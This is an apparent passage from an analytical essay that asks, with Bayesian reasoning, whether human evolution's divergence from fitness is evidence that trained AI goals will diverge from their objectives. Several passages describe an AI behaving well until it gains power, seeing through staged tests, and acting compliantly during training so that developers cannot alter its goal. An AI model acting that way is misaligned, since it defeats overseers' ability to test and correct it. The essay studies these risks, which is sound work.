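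Accepting Whitmire's reply still gives only a weak lower limit. Baak and Snoek (2026) accept it in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* and count humanity as one observed civilisation. If the expected number of communicating civilisations in the observable universe is n, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−n). Setting this chance to 5% gives a lower limit of 0.051 for n, almost the same as the bound for a single trial, and for the same reason.

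Carter's argument applies less directly to goal divergence. No one could have been on a lifeless planet to ask about life, but a species that pursued only fitness might still have been intelligent enough to ask about AI. If so, there could have been observers even if human goals had not diverged from fitness.

Since mere existence may be uninformative, much of the research uses the date at which life began. The argument goes back at least to Lineweaver and Davis, in *What can rapid terrestrial biogenesis tell us about life in the universe?*, who held that the speed of life's appearance tells us more than the fact of it. Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, put this to the test. In their model, life starts at random on a habitable planet at a constant rate λ, so the chance that it has started within t billion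 years is

1 − e^(−λt)

They also allow for the time evolution needs to produce anyone who can wonder about it. If that takes a few billion years, observers can find themselves only on planets where life began fairly early. Call the period in which life had to begin the window. If λ is very large, life starts almost immediately, and an early start is practically certain. If λ is tiny, life that begins within the window is equally likely to begin at any point in it. The likelihood ratio between a large and a tiny λ is then roughly

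length of the window / time life actually took to appear

Spiegel and Turner's optimistic figures, a window of 3 billion years with life appearing within 0.2 billion, give a ratio of 15. Their conservative figures, 0.9 and 0.8 billion years, give a ratio of 1.1, which is practically no evidence. To get a decisive ratio of 300, they would have to suppose that life appeared within 10 million years, and they know of no direct evidence that it did.

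They then tried three priors on the optimistic figures. The evidence barely changed the results under two of them: a prior that treated all values of λ as equally likely, which favoured common life, and one that treated all average waiting times as equally likely, which favoured rare life. The evidence made much difference only under the third prior, which treated every order of magnitude of λ from 0.001 to 1,000 per billion years as equally likely. Under that prior, the probability that λ is below 1 fell from 50% to 12%. Even this result depends on where the range begins, because extending it to still smaller rates makes very rare life more probable again.

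Lineweaver and Davis had been much more confident that life is common. Spiegel and Turner trace that confidence to an unstated uniform prior on the probability that life arises within the first billion years. Brewer had already made much the same criticism in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008). Laplace's rule also puts a uniform prior on a probability, and here that prior led Lineweaver and Davis to treat an assumption as a finding.

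Kipping's 2020 analysis gets more information from the same planet. He treats the time intelligence takes to evolve as a second unknown and estimates both together. He also compares only very fast and very slow origins of life, so the ratio doesn't depend on a prior over the rates in between. In the simplest case the ratio is at least T/2t, where T is the Earth's habitable lifespan, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time from the start of habitability to the first sign of life. If the first sign is a set of disputed carbon deposits, t is about 0.3 billion years and the minimum ratio is 8.7. If it is the undisputed microfossils, which are younger, the minimum drops to 2.8.

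A newer estimate dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. Using that date, Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, calculates a ratio of 13, above the conventional threshold of 10 for strong evidence. He warns that the date may turn out to be wrong and that conditions like Earth's may be rare. A ratio of 13 would still raise a starting probability of 1% to only about 12%.

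The prior also dominates the estimate in the human case. Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, also find that the prior influences the answer most when the data consist of one inhabited planet. The date of life's origin adds information because it is a measurement, and a model can predict how early it should fall if life arises easily. A similar gain is harder to get in the human case, because goal divergence, as the likelihood reading uses it, is only a yes or a no. To learn more from it, one would need a model of how far or how soon humans should have diverged if divergence were rare.

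Kipping's odds concern what would happen if Earth's history ran again, and he cautions that they apply to other planets only where conditions are sufficiently similar. That caution matters even more when generalizing from human evolution to AI training. Someone could become confident that a second run of human evolution would again produce creatures who like sweets and use contraception, and still have learned little about gradient descent.

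Spiegel and Turner thought that a second, independent origin of life would be far better evidence than more information about the first, partly because our existence doesn't guarantee that we would observe it. A second case of divergence would raise the uniform-prior estimate from 67% to 75%, the Beta(1, 9) estimate from 18% to 25%, and the confidence bound from 5% to 22%.

### What the calculation assumes

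Every number above for p needs a defined class, including a rule for what counts as one trial. There are about eight billion people alive, and entering them into Laplace's rule one by one would make divergence look all but certain. But they inherited their wants from the same evolutionary history, so their shared tastes are one result of selection, observed eight billion times. (Which other cases belong in the class is a separate dispute.)

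The draw also has to be fair, which means that a case's chance of being noticed can't depend on how it turned out. If people searched for an example of divergence and cited whichever one they found, they would find one at almost any value of p. The likelihood ratio would then be close to 1, and each person in the table would keep their original estimate.

Finally, the trials must be exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, a person would give a set of outcomes the same probability in any order. Tosses of one drawing pin meet this condition, but a toss of a drawing pin followed by a toss of a bottle cap does not if the person knows that their shapes differ. The pin's result may then be a poor guide to the cap's. Laplace saw this difficulty in his own example, remarking that the sunrise is far more certain than his rule suggests to anyone who understands what governs the days and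 seasons.

A person who doubts that evolution and AI training are exchangeable can still use the rule at a discount. Suppose she gives a 30% probability to the two having the same p, and otherwise treats p for AI training as a separate unknown about which humans tell her nothing. With uniform priors throughout, her estimate for AI is

0.3 × 2/3 + 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.55

The human case has raised her estimate from 50% to 55%. If she had started from a Beta(1, 9) prior, it would have raised her estimate from 10% to about 12%.

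## Which cases count, and how the human case was chosen

Suppose a sixty-year-old woman smokes and runs marathons, and an insurer wants to know how likely she is to die within a year. In its records, 2% of smokers her age die within a year, but only 0.3% of marathon runners her age do. The insurer has had only one other customer who did both at sixty, and that customer died.

This is the reference class problem, which arises when people can classify an event in various ways and its probability changes with the classification (Hájek, 2007). Philosophers usually treat it as a difficulty for those who define probability as a frequency. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that rival definitions, including probability as degree of belief, have their own versions of it. Someone who starts from a Beta prior therefore has the problem too, because she must decide which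 past cases to add to her imaginary ones.

An insurer with thousands of policies can find out which customer groupings predict well. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that purely statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. The first AI with general intelligence is an individual case, so people have to choose its reference class by arguing about which similarities matter.

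### General intelligence as the entry requirement

Yudkowsky counts only outer optimisers that have produced a general intelligence, which leaves him with one case, human evolution. In item 15 of *AGI Ruin* he also draws a lesson from its timing. Farming came about 40,000 years into what he describes as a 50,000-year takeoff of modern humans, and it did not immediately break their alignment with fitness. That alignment broke later, when contraception and much other technology arrived very quickly compared with the pace of natural selection.

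Yudkowsky expects some readers to prefer other data, and says that such a reader has "an inside view, which they will label an outside view". An outside view estimates a probability by counting similar cases, and an inside view works it out from a theory of the case at hand. He objects that these readers claim to be counting cases when they have already used a theory to choose which cases to count.

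Yudkowsky's complaint is fair, but it also applies to his own class of cases, because it takes a theory to say that general intelligence matters more than, for example, training by gradient descent. In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about AI risk, a character called Simplicia objects that people train deep learning systems for very specific tasks all the time, which seems to her to contradict the idea that training for something can't produce it. There are vastly more such systems than there are intelligent species, and Yudkowsky's requirement of general intelligence excludes nearly all of them.

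He excludes them because a network that sorts photographs can't invent anything comparable to the condom. If divergence appears mainly in systems that can invent new ways to achieve their goals, then even a million photo sorters that don't diverge are weak evidence about general intelligences. But accepting this reason means relying on a view about what causes divergence, which the likelihood reading was not supposed to need.

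### All evolved animals

Without the intelligence requirement, every animal with a brain counts as a case. *Biomimetic alignment* asks whether evolution has already solved a biological version of the alignment problem, in which genes correspond to the developers and the brain to the AI.

Which cases count depends on whether one judges animals by their behaviour or by what they pursue. In their usual surroundings, most animals behave in ways that help their genes spread, so judged by behaviour, evolution has succeeded millions of times. But goal divergence concerns what a system pursues, and no animal has the concept of fitness. When their surroundings change, animals often keep following the old proxy for fitness. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, pursue light, if they pursue anything. They find the water at night by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon, and near a town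 they crawl towards the street lamps.

It is also hard to say how many cases the class contains. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) lists animals that evolved impressive intelligence separately from humans, including octopuses, crows and elephants, all of which use tools. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. The human lineage split from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago.

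Counting humans, that makes four lineages, but shared ancestry can make them fewer than four separate trials. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of eyes, which differ greatly between humans, octopuses and fruit flies. All of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which their common ancestor already had. They suggest that some obscure mechanism from the same period might likewise underlie all later intelligence. Similarly, if the wormlike ancestor already learned by repeating whatever felt rewarding, and its descendants inherited that way of wanting things, then the failure of all four lineages to want fitness is closer to one result than to four.

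### Selective breeding

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks animal breeding is a better one. He expects that humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely behave that way across the range of things humans now do. If the smartest of these friendly humans carefully continued the breeding, he finds it plausible that it would break down only at a level far beyond current human abilities. *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* adds that breeders choose the surroundings their animals live in, much as developers choose the text a model learns from.

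Whether AI development resembles natural selection may be a matter of degree. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, because AI systems vary, some do better than others, and the successful ones pass on their features. But they call a process less Darwinian when its lineages borrow more from one another, when it makes larger leaps, and above all when intelligent agents direct it more heavily. AI development differs from the standard case in all three ways. They think domestication is a better model, since people can select for traits such as docility.

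Boudry and Friederich argue against a different prediction, that competition will make AI systems selfish, so they don't address how often trained systems diverge from their training objective. They do give a reason to put less weight on human evolution. They also warn that AI systems could "go feral" and start reproducing without human supervision, in which case natural selection would fully apply to them.

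Defenders of the argument from human evolution have two replies. The first is that breeders control only what they check. Natural selection has a similar limit. Tigers are bright orange because their prey have trouble telling orange from green, so they are hidden from deer but conspicuous to humans. Breeders who wanted pugs got dogs with breathing problems, even though they knew dogs well, and developers know far less about the inside of a network. A critic replied that developers can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, while no breeder could get a dog to speak perfect English. That gives developers an advantage only if they know which examples to choose.

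The other reply is that dogs never gain a much wider range of options after they are bred, as an AI might after training. An AI that works as a chat assistant has few options. If it later becomes able to seize power, it will have many more, and some of them will probably satisfy its preferences better than serving people does. Human ancestors went through a comparable change when they moved from foraging to industrial technology.

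Developers also can't easily test for this. They might hand over power gradually, but a disloyal AI could behave well until it had enough, like a disloyal general who receives one battalion at a time. They might stage a false opportunity to take power, but the AI would have to believe the opportunity was real, and a capable AI may see through it.

This second reply is a good objection to using dogs as evidence about very capable AI. It is weaker against Christiano's own claim, because he was describing people and allowed that the programme would eventually break down. It is still disputed whether AI systems will gain dangerous options before or after that point. Counting cases can't settle this, because nobody has bred a general intelligence, so there are no examples of the kind Christiano had in mind.

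### Learning within a lifetime

Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, proposes looking at how each person's values develop instead of at natural selection. The outer process is then learning within a lifetime, and its result is the person's values. The brain's reward system drives this learning by making some experiences feel good and strengthening the thoughts that led to them.

One of Pope's reasons is that learning changes a brain's thinking directly, as gradient descent changes a network's, whereas selection only changes the genes that specify the learner. He also uses this difference to explain why humans diverged from fitness. Another reason is that a genome has very few parameters compared with a brain or even a current network. He adds that researchers can observe learning and experiment on it as it happens, but remain unsure which selection pressures made humans intelligent.

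Pope put rough numbers on this. Of all the evidence about how goals relate to the process that produced them, he gave about 60% of the weight to human learning, 4% to human evolution and 36% to everything else, including results from machine learning. He called these weights not very deeply considered, and later wrote that he had moved a good deal of weight to machine learning. Taken at face value, they leave evolution almost no influence. If the human case raises the evolutionary part of someone's estimate from 50% to 67%, as it does under Laplace's rule, the whole estimate rises by

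0.04 × 17 = 0.7 percentage points

However, changing to this class doesn't remove the divergence. Pope says that humans are misaligned with their own reward. He imagines a button that would maximally stimulate a person's reward system but kill a beloved relative. Most people wouldn't press it, so they must value something other than reward.

Pope is optimistic because of what people come to value. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without them, and Pope doesn't expect that person to wipe dogs out after becoming very powerful. Similarly, a developer who rewards an AI for helping people might get one that cares about people rather than reward, and might be pleased with it. On this view, learned values diverge from the reward as often as Yudkowsky thinks, but the results are easier to predict and often harmless.

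### Why billions of people are not billions of trials

Pope also argues that human learning supplies far more data than human evolution does. The species evolved only once, he says, but each of the billions of people is a separate data point, with a somewhat different reward system and upbringing.

These cases are separate but not independent, because everyone has a human brain, with much the same reward system and way of learning.

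Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, which they meet when they interview several people from the same household. If n people's results are correlated to a degree ρ because of what the people have in common, they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent people. When n is very large, this is almost exactly 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.1, eight billion people are worth ten independent cases, and if ρ is 0.5 they are worth two. Another billion births would make practically no difference. A new kind of mind would.

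The right value of ρ depends on the question. If the question is how upbringing affects values while the brain stays the same, people differ a great deal, and Pope's billions of people are useful. That question is relevant to AI because developers choose what a system learns from. But all those people are close to a single case if the question is whether a mind of a different design would come to value what its training rewards.

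### Evolution as the counterpart of a whole research field

If within-lifetime learning corresponds to a training run, evolution may correspond to machine learning research as a whole. Researchers try out designs, then keep and modify the ones that do well. Each design goes through its own training, just as each genome builds a brain that then learns.

This mapping separates two gaps. People's values differ from what their reward systems reinforce, just as an AI's goals could differ from its training objective. People's values also differ from fitness, just as an AI's goals could differ from what its developers were trying to build. Human divergence from fitness is therefore evidence only about the second gap, and whether an AI's goals would differ from its training objective needs other evidence.

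The mapping also affects how to treat testing. MacAskill objects to the argument from human evolution on the grounds that developers can watch an AI in many environments, including ones designed to trip it up, and can look inside it with interpretability tools. A defender of the argument replied that it concerns a single training run, and that people who examine and adjust the result are acting outside that run. This reply doesn't work if evolution corresponds to the field, because checking and adjusting are then part of the outer process. But natural selection also tested every generation and discarded the failures, and humans still ended up with proxies, so the developers' advantage must come from their foresight and how quickly they learn of mistakes.

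Estimates of the second advantage differ. One estimate is that fitness takes about fifty years to register, long enough to count grandchildren, while a developer's cycle takes about five months, which makes the developer 120 times faster. An opponent replied that selection needs thousands of years to produce a noticeable trait in a mammal, which would make the developer at least thousands of times faster. Both comparisons may mislead because they use calendar time, and an AI can do more thinking in five months than a person does in a lifetime.

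### Whether anyone picked the case because it fits

With this many classes available, an advocate could choose whichever one supported his conclusion. Suppose he has five cases to choose from, each diverges independently with probability p, and he cites a diverging one if he can find it. The probability that he finds one is

1 − (1 − p)^5

If p is 80%, the chance that at least one of five cases fits his claim is 99.97%. If p is 20%, it is still 67%. His example therefore favours the higher value by a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. If he had chosen one case before knowing its outcome, the ratio would have been 80/20, or 4. With twenty cases to choose from, it falls to 1.01, so his audience learns almost nothing about p from the example.

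Human evolution probably wasn't chosen in this way, because people interested in AI cite it for different purposes. As Shulman and Bostrom recount, Hans Moravec and David Chalmers used it to argue that engineers could build human-level AI, since a blind process had already produced human intelligence. That argument doesn't depend on whether humans pursue fitness. Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, cites humans as a case of successful alignment. If humans cared only about fitness, optimists would very likely be citing them today.

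People had more freedom in choosing the class. One critic said that knowing about natural selection doesn't help predict which training algorithm will work better, and asked why it should help predict disaster. This doesn't refute the argument, because a comparison can be useful for one purpose and useless for others. But people who choose evolution over human learning or breeding can't justify that choice by evolution's record of predicting how networks behave.

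### What observers could have seen

A case can mislead even if nobody picked it, because nobody may have been able to observe a different one. This is called an observation selection effect, and Carter's argument about life on Earth is an example. Shulman and Bostrom study the same effect for the claim that intelligence evolves easily.

They use a thought experiment to show that philosophers disagree about how to reason here. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you reason as if you were chosen at random from all the people who exist. Heads would put everyone in the first ten rooms and tails only 1% of them, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with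 more people in them. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so the two effects cancel and the probability of heads returns to 1/2.

The selection effect applies only to traits that observers need in order to exist. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. Suppose it exists on either 1% or 100% of the planets that have observers. Finding it on Earth then favours the 100% hypothesis by 100 to 1, because people could have existed without bats. Goal divergence can be treated the same way if species that pursue fitness wonder about AI as often as species whose goals diverge from it. If only diverging species ever wonder about AI, the selection effect applies to goal divergence as it does to intelligence.

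There are possibilities in between. Let p be the share of intelligent species that diverge, and let s be how likely a fitness-pursuing species is to ask about AI, compared with a diverging one. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, if we treat ourselves as a random choice from the species that ask, the probability that we diverge is

p / (p + (1 − p) × s)

| Value of s | Probability if p is 20% | Probability if p is 80% | Likelihood ratio |
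|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 89% | 2.7 |
| 0.1 | 71% | 98% | 1.4 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1 |

Under the Self-Indication Assumption, the ratio stays at 4 for every value of s if both hypotheses allow the same number of intelligent species, because one hypothesis then has four times as many diverging species for us to belong to as the other.

It seems unlikely that s is close to 0. A species that cared only about spreading its genes would have plenty of uses for intelligent machines, and good reason to ask whether they would do as they were told. It might still take less interest in the question than people do, since people study many things out of curiosity. (Whether natural selection could produce such a species at all is a question about the cause of divergence.)

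Humanity's large population is poor evidence that divergence is safe. If divergence tends to destroy a species soon after it develops advanced technology, only species it hasn't yet destroyed can discuss the question. Cannell points to the absence of ruins from earlier species, which is a better kind of evidence because humans could have evolved whether or not such ruins existed. But we would also expect no ruins if no earlier species on Earth had become intelligent enough to build anything, and in that case there were no earlier trials to count as successes.

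### Estimates for each class

The table shows the Beta formula's result for each class under a uniform prior and under the Beta(1, 9) prior of someone who expected divergence to be uncommon.

| Class | Independent cases | Outcome | Estimate, uniform prior | Estimate, Beta(1, 9) prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer optimisers that produced general intelligence | 1 | Diverged | 67% | 18% |
| Intelligent animal lineages, judged by what they pursue | 4 at most | All diverged | 83% | 36% |
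| The same lineages, judged by how well their genes spread | 4 at most | None diverged | 17% | 7% |
| General intelligences produced by selective breeding | 0 | None to observe | 50% | 10% |
| Within-lifetime learning, if one brain design is one case | 1 | Diverged from reward | 67% | 18% |
| Within-lifetime learning, if ρ is 0.1 | 10 | Diverged from reward | 92% | 55% |
| Evolution as the counterpart of machine learning research | 1 | Diverged from fitness | 67% | 18% |

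The bottom row gives an estimate of how often an AI's goals will differ from what its developers wanted, while the rows on within-lifetime learning give estimates of how often they will differ from the reward. Either can happen without the other. An AI that perfectly pursued a badly chosen reward would fail its developers without diverging from the reward. An AI that came to care about people instead of the reward for helping them would diverge from the reward, but it might do exactly what its developers hoped.

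## Mechanism: what general cause the human case is said to show

The mechanism reading needs a stated cause, and proponents have suggested three for the human divergence. Hubinger and colleagues argue that many goals fit the training data equally well, and that a proxy is often simpler or easier to compute than the true measure. Yudkowsky argues that nothing corrects a goal that scores well in training but leads to different outcomes in new situations.

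### Many goals fit the same training data

Natural selection acts on animals' wants only through their behaviour. As long as sweet foods contained calories, an ape that wanted sweetness left as many descendants as one that wanted calories, so selection could not favour one over the other.

AI training also scores behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an AI that earns reward whenever a lamp is on. In training, the only way to light the lamp is to press a button, which turns it on ten seconds later. An AI that wants light and an AI that wants to press buttons will both press as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light, not the press, which is a clue to the right goal, but both AIs earn the same reward whether or not they have picked up on it. If someone later disconnects the lamp, only the AI that wants light has a reason to stop pressing.

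Hubinger and colleagues conclude that most systems that do well in such training will have a wrong goal, because many wrong goals are compatible with doing well and only one right goal is. This assumes that training is about equally likely to settle on any of these goals. If there are 99 wrong goals and all 100 are equally likely, the right one has a 1% chance. But if training is 99 times as likely to settle on the right goal as on any particular wrong one, its chance is 50%. To support their conclusion, they would therefore need to show which goals training favours.

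### A proxy costs less than the true measure

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about spreading its genes. To see why it should avoid stubbing its toe, the child would have to work out that an injury now slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain can skip this calculation and just plan a route around the table, because selection already favored the dislike of pain for its effect on reproduction.

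A goal of genetic fitness would also have taken up more room in the genome. Early humans could not see DNA or infer that it existed, so their genes would have had to encode a model of heredity. Food and pain need much shorter descriptions because humans can sense them directly.

In AI training, the same reasoning might apply to a cleaning robot that developers score on how clean the floor is. A robot that just wants to sweep dusty floors scores well in training without having to work out how sweeping affects cleanliness. Once it has the chance, it will scatter the dust again so that it can keep sweeping.

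Proxies may also come first because gradient descent improves a network in small steps. To pursue a proxy, a network has to predict how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the true measure, it may also have to predict how the proxy affects the measure, and this extra ability is useless until the rest works. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a system to become good at pursuing proxies first and perhaps better aligned later. In item 16, Yudkowsky makes a similar claim about the first solutions a search finds, but he doesn't mention the later improvement.

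### Nothing corrects a goal that scores well

In item 21 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky contrasts beliefs with goals. An early human who thought lions were harmless was likely to die young, so selection favoured brains that learned what the world was like. The resulting skill at reasoning worked far beyond the savannah and eventually took people to the Moon. By contrast, an early human who wanted sweetness instead of nourishment faced no comparable penalty.

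Gradient descent likewise corrects a network's wrong predictions. But if two goals would lead the network to the same outputs on every training example, they would produce the same loss, so the loss would not lead gradient descent to replace one with the other.

The lamp example explains how a wrong goal can survive training. Yudkowsky adds that skills will carry over to new situations *better* than goals do. His reason, in item 22, is that general intelligence has a fairly simple underlying structure, so a search for good performance tends to find it, while alignment has no such structure.

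### Illustrating a cause and confirming it

Teachers often compare electric current to water in a pipe. This helps pupils understand why a thin wire resists current more than a thick one, but measuring water pipes would not make a physicist more confident about electricity. By contrast, a toxicologist who finds that a chemical gives rats cancer has some evidence about what it does to people.

Proponents can use human evolution as evidence for a cause of misalignment or only as an illustration of it. One defender of Soares described it as a way to notice features of AI training that make misalignment more likely, and added that people who have noticed them can stop thinking about evolution and think directly about AI. Used this way, the human case illustrates a cause, but any reason to think that cause is more probable has to come from arguments about AI.

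The human case confirms a cause only if its likelihood ratio is above 1. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues, 2016) describes a disagreement among philosophers over whether an argument from analogy can ever confirm anything. Paul Bartha thinks it can't, because people already knew the facts in the analogy and had taken them into account. In his view, a good analogy only makes a hypothesis plausible enough to deserve a non-negligible prior. Mary Hesse thinks an analogy can sometimes confirm a hypothesis if the two systems share a real property.

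Bartha's objection seems too strong as a general rule about known facts. Astronomers had known about an oddity in Mercury's orbit for decades before Einstein's theory of gravity explained it, and physicists still counted this as strong evidence for the theory. But Einstein's theory gave the size of the effect, while the proposed causes of goal divergence imply only that humans would want *something* that used to go along with fitness. A vague prediction like this is easier for rival explanations to match.

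### Comparing the two mechanisms stage by stage

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel asks when researchers may apply a causal claim about one population to another. Russo (2009) reviews his answer in *Comparative process tracing*. Steel starts from a problem he calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers seem to need to know a chemical's effect on people before they can tell whether rats are a good guide to it, which would make the rat studies unnecessary.

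Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers learn how the mechanism works in rats, then compare it with the human one only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by moulds. Rats turned out to be the closest animal model for humans, but researchers also found significant differences in how the two species metabolise it.

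Steel also states when the inference is valid. Suppose a chemical promotes cancer in rats, and none of the pathways through which it acts has the opposite effect. It then promotes cancer in humans too, provided that in at least some humans the mechanism is present and no "disrupting factor" blocks it. The inference gives only the direction of the effect, so even a perfect match between evolution and AI training would not show how often AI systems diverge.

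For the ambiguity of training data, the stage most likely to differ is the choice of situations. Nobody arranged the ancestral environment to separate sweetness from calories, but developers can add mazes with blue doors. Varied training is thus a possible disrupting factor, and it did change the agent's goal in CoinRun. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on it for complicated goals. For every simpler goal that training might find first, developers would need a situation in which it conflicts with the intended one. If the intended goal takes k bits to describe, there are

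2^k − 1

shorter descriptions, which makes 1,023 for a 10-bit goal and about a million for a 20-bit goal. However, a single situation can rule out many goals at once. If each new situation eliminated half of the remaining rivals, about twenty would be enough to deal with a million. The harder problem is a rival that conflicts with the intended goal only in situations developers can't stage, such as a real opportunity to take power.

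If the proposed cause is that the true measure takes too much information to specify, the comparison should focus on how a goal gets into the system. Hubinger and colleagues note that selection has to specify a brain through DNA, which they call an "information funnel", whereas gradient descent sets a network's parameters directly. A network trained on text may also read about its own training, while early humans had no way to learn about genes. The human case is therefore a poor guide to how much information a trained network needs to represent a goal.

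The computing demand illustrated by the child's toe applies better to AI, because an AI also has limited time to choose an action. But evolution and training differ in what is easy to compute. One critic observed that a mutation can set off a very long chain of chemical events with little burden on the organism, while a network has to reach its answer in relatively few consecutive steps. Even if both processes favour goals that are easy to compute, they may favour different ones.

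If the general cause is a lack of correction, the important stage comes after the distribution shift. Natural selection was too slow to keep up with the contraceptive pill, but developers can resume gradient descent as soon as they notice a problem.

An AI that understands its training might remove this advantage. Hubinger and colleagues describe an AI that moves around a small grid for five rounds. The developers reward it for reaching corner A, but it wants to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. They can adjust it after each of the first two rounds, but not later. If it heads for B in the first round, they change its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both of the first two rounds, it keeps its goal and reaches B in the other three. No ancestral human behaved well to stop natural selection from altering them, so the human case can't be used to estimate how often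 an AI would do this. Correction could fail more badly in AI training than in evolution.

Another difference is that selection shapes genes, and each brain then learns most of its wants. A defender of the argument tried to remove this difference by replacing selection with an imaginary engineer. She designs human brains to spread their genes, so she gives them a dislike of injury and a liking for sugar. A hundred thousand years later, people explore imaginary landscapes in video games and take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. The drives she gives them correspond to a reward function, and human learning corresponds to AI training. This version therefore relies on similarities between brains and networks rather than between selection and gradient descent.

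### Evidence that passes through a shared assumption

Dardashti and colleagues study a more exotic case. Stephen Hawking predicted that black holes emit faint heat radiation, which nobody has observed. William Unruh later noticed that sound in a moving fluid can obey equations of the same form. Sound can't escape a region where the fluid flows inward faster than sound travels, much as light can't escape a black hole. Physicists have built such "dumb holes" in the laboratory and looked for the sound equivalent of Hawking's radiation.

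Researchers disagree about what these experiments can establish. One physicist called them amusing feats of engineering that "won't teach us anything about black holes". Dardashti and colleagues reply that a result in a fluid can raise the probability that black holes emit radiation, but only through an assumption that both models share. Physicists support this assumption with "universality arguments", which aim to show that the effect doesn't depend on the fine details of the medium. *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* (2018), a critical reply, also identifies these arguments as the intended justification for drawing conclusions about black holes from laboratory results. If the arguments fail, the experiments provide evidence only about fluids.

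The same structure works for human evolution. Let A be an assumption about outer optimisers in general, E the divergence of humans and T the divergence of a future AI. If E bears on T only through A, then

P(T after E) = P(T if not A) + P(A after E) × (P(T if A) − P(T if not A))

Suppose that T has a probability of 60% if A is true and 20% if it is false, and that E favours A by a likelihood ratio of 3. These figures are only for illustration. The effect of the human case then depends on how probable A was beforehand:

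| Probability of A before E | Probability of A after E | Estimate for AI before E | Estimate for AI after E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 25% | 24% | 30% |
| 50% | 75% | 40% | 50% |
| 95% | 98% | 58% | 59% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 60% |

The human case matters most to someone who is unsure about A, because someone who already accepts A can use humans only as an illustration. The estimate also cannot rise above 60%, however many species one adds. Dardashti and colleagues find a similar limit in their model, where evidence from even a very wide range of fluids and other media would not conclusively confirm Hawking's prediction.

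In the account based on ambiguous data, A is the assumption that a process that responds only to behaviour can't distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour. This is true almost by definition, so it belongs in the bottom row. Humans illustrate it vividly, but someone who understands it doesn't need them as evidence.

In the account based on limited resources, A is the assumption that a search with limited resources usually settles on a proxy when the true measure takes more resources to use. This assumption could be false, so human evolution could in principle support it. It also has some independent support, since Hubinger and colleagues cite a finding that neural networks are more likely to fit a simple function to their training data even when nothing in the training explicitly penalises complexity. But someone would still have to show that a wrong goal is the simpler one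 in a particular AI's training.

Yudkowsky's account depends on the assumption that outer optimisers find general skills more readily than general goals. His independent support for this is a theoretical claim about the structure of intelligence. Someone who doubts that claim should start at the low end of the range of probabilities for A, and the human case will then change their estimate only a little.

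The human case also lacks an advantage that Dardashti and colleagues claim for laboratory work, where experimenters set up a fluid to match their model's assumptions and then collect new data. Nobody set up human evolution to test a theory of goal divergence, and people knew its outcome before they proposed the theories.

### Whether natural selection is a form of gradient descent

A mathematical proof that selection and gradient descent are the same process could serve as a universality argument. An AI safety researcher has published such a proof for a simplified model of selection. In the model, a parent produces an exact copy of itself and a slightly mutated copy, and the fitter copy is more likely to become the next parent.

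Suppose a genome consists of two numbers. Raising the first increases fitness three times as steeply as raising the second. A mutation is equally likely to raise or lower either number by the same tiny amount, s. The mutant's chance of beating the exact copy might then be:

first number raised: 53%

first number lowered: 47%

second number raised: 51%

second number lowered: 49%

Each of the four mutations happens a quarter of the time, so on average the first number changes by (0.53 − 0.47) × s/4 = 0.015s and the second by (0.51 − 0.49) × s/4 = 0.005s. The average step is three times as large in the first direction as in the second, the same ratio as the slopes, so selection has followed the gradient without anyone calculating it.

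The general proof needs six conditions, and natural selection does not fully meet any of them.

| Condition in the proof | Natural selection |
|---|---|
| Each genome has a fixed fitness. | Fitness changes with the surroundings and with what other organisms do. |
| The genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers. | DNA is a string of separate letters, and its length can change. |
| Mutations are equally likely in every direction. | Some mutations are more likely than others. |
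| Mutations are infinitesimally small. | Most are small compared with the genome, but not infinitesimal. |
| The population is never larger than two. | Populations are usually large, with many mutations spreading at once. |
| Organisms do not mix their genes. | Sexual reproduction mixes them. |

The researcher sketched a second version without the last two conditions. It requires genes to eventually mix throughout the population, so new species cannot form.

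A critic replied that even the simplified model is not equivalent to stochastic gradient descent, the version of gradient descent that developers use. This method estimates the slopes from a small random batch of training examples, so the errors in the estimate depend on which examples are drawn. Suppose two parameters have an average slope of zero, but every example pushes both up or both down. Stochastic gradient descent will always move them together, while the selection model will move them independently. The researcher accepted that he had not shown that the random errors match, but considered this a minor detail.

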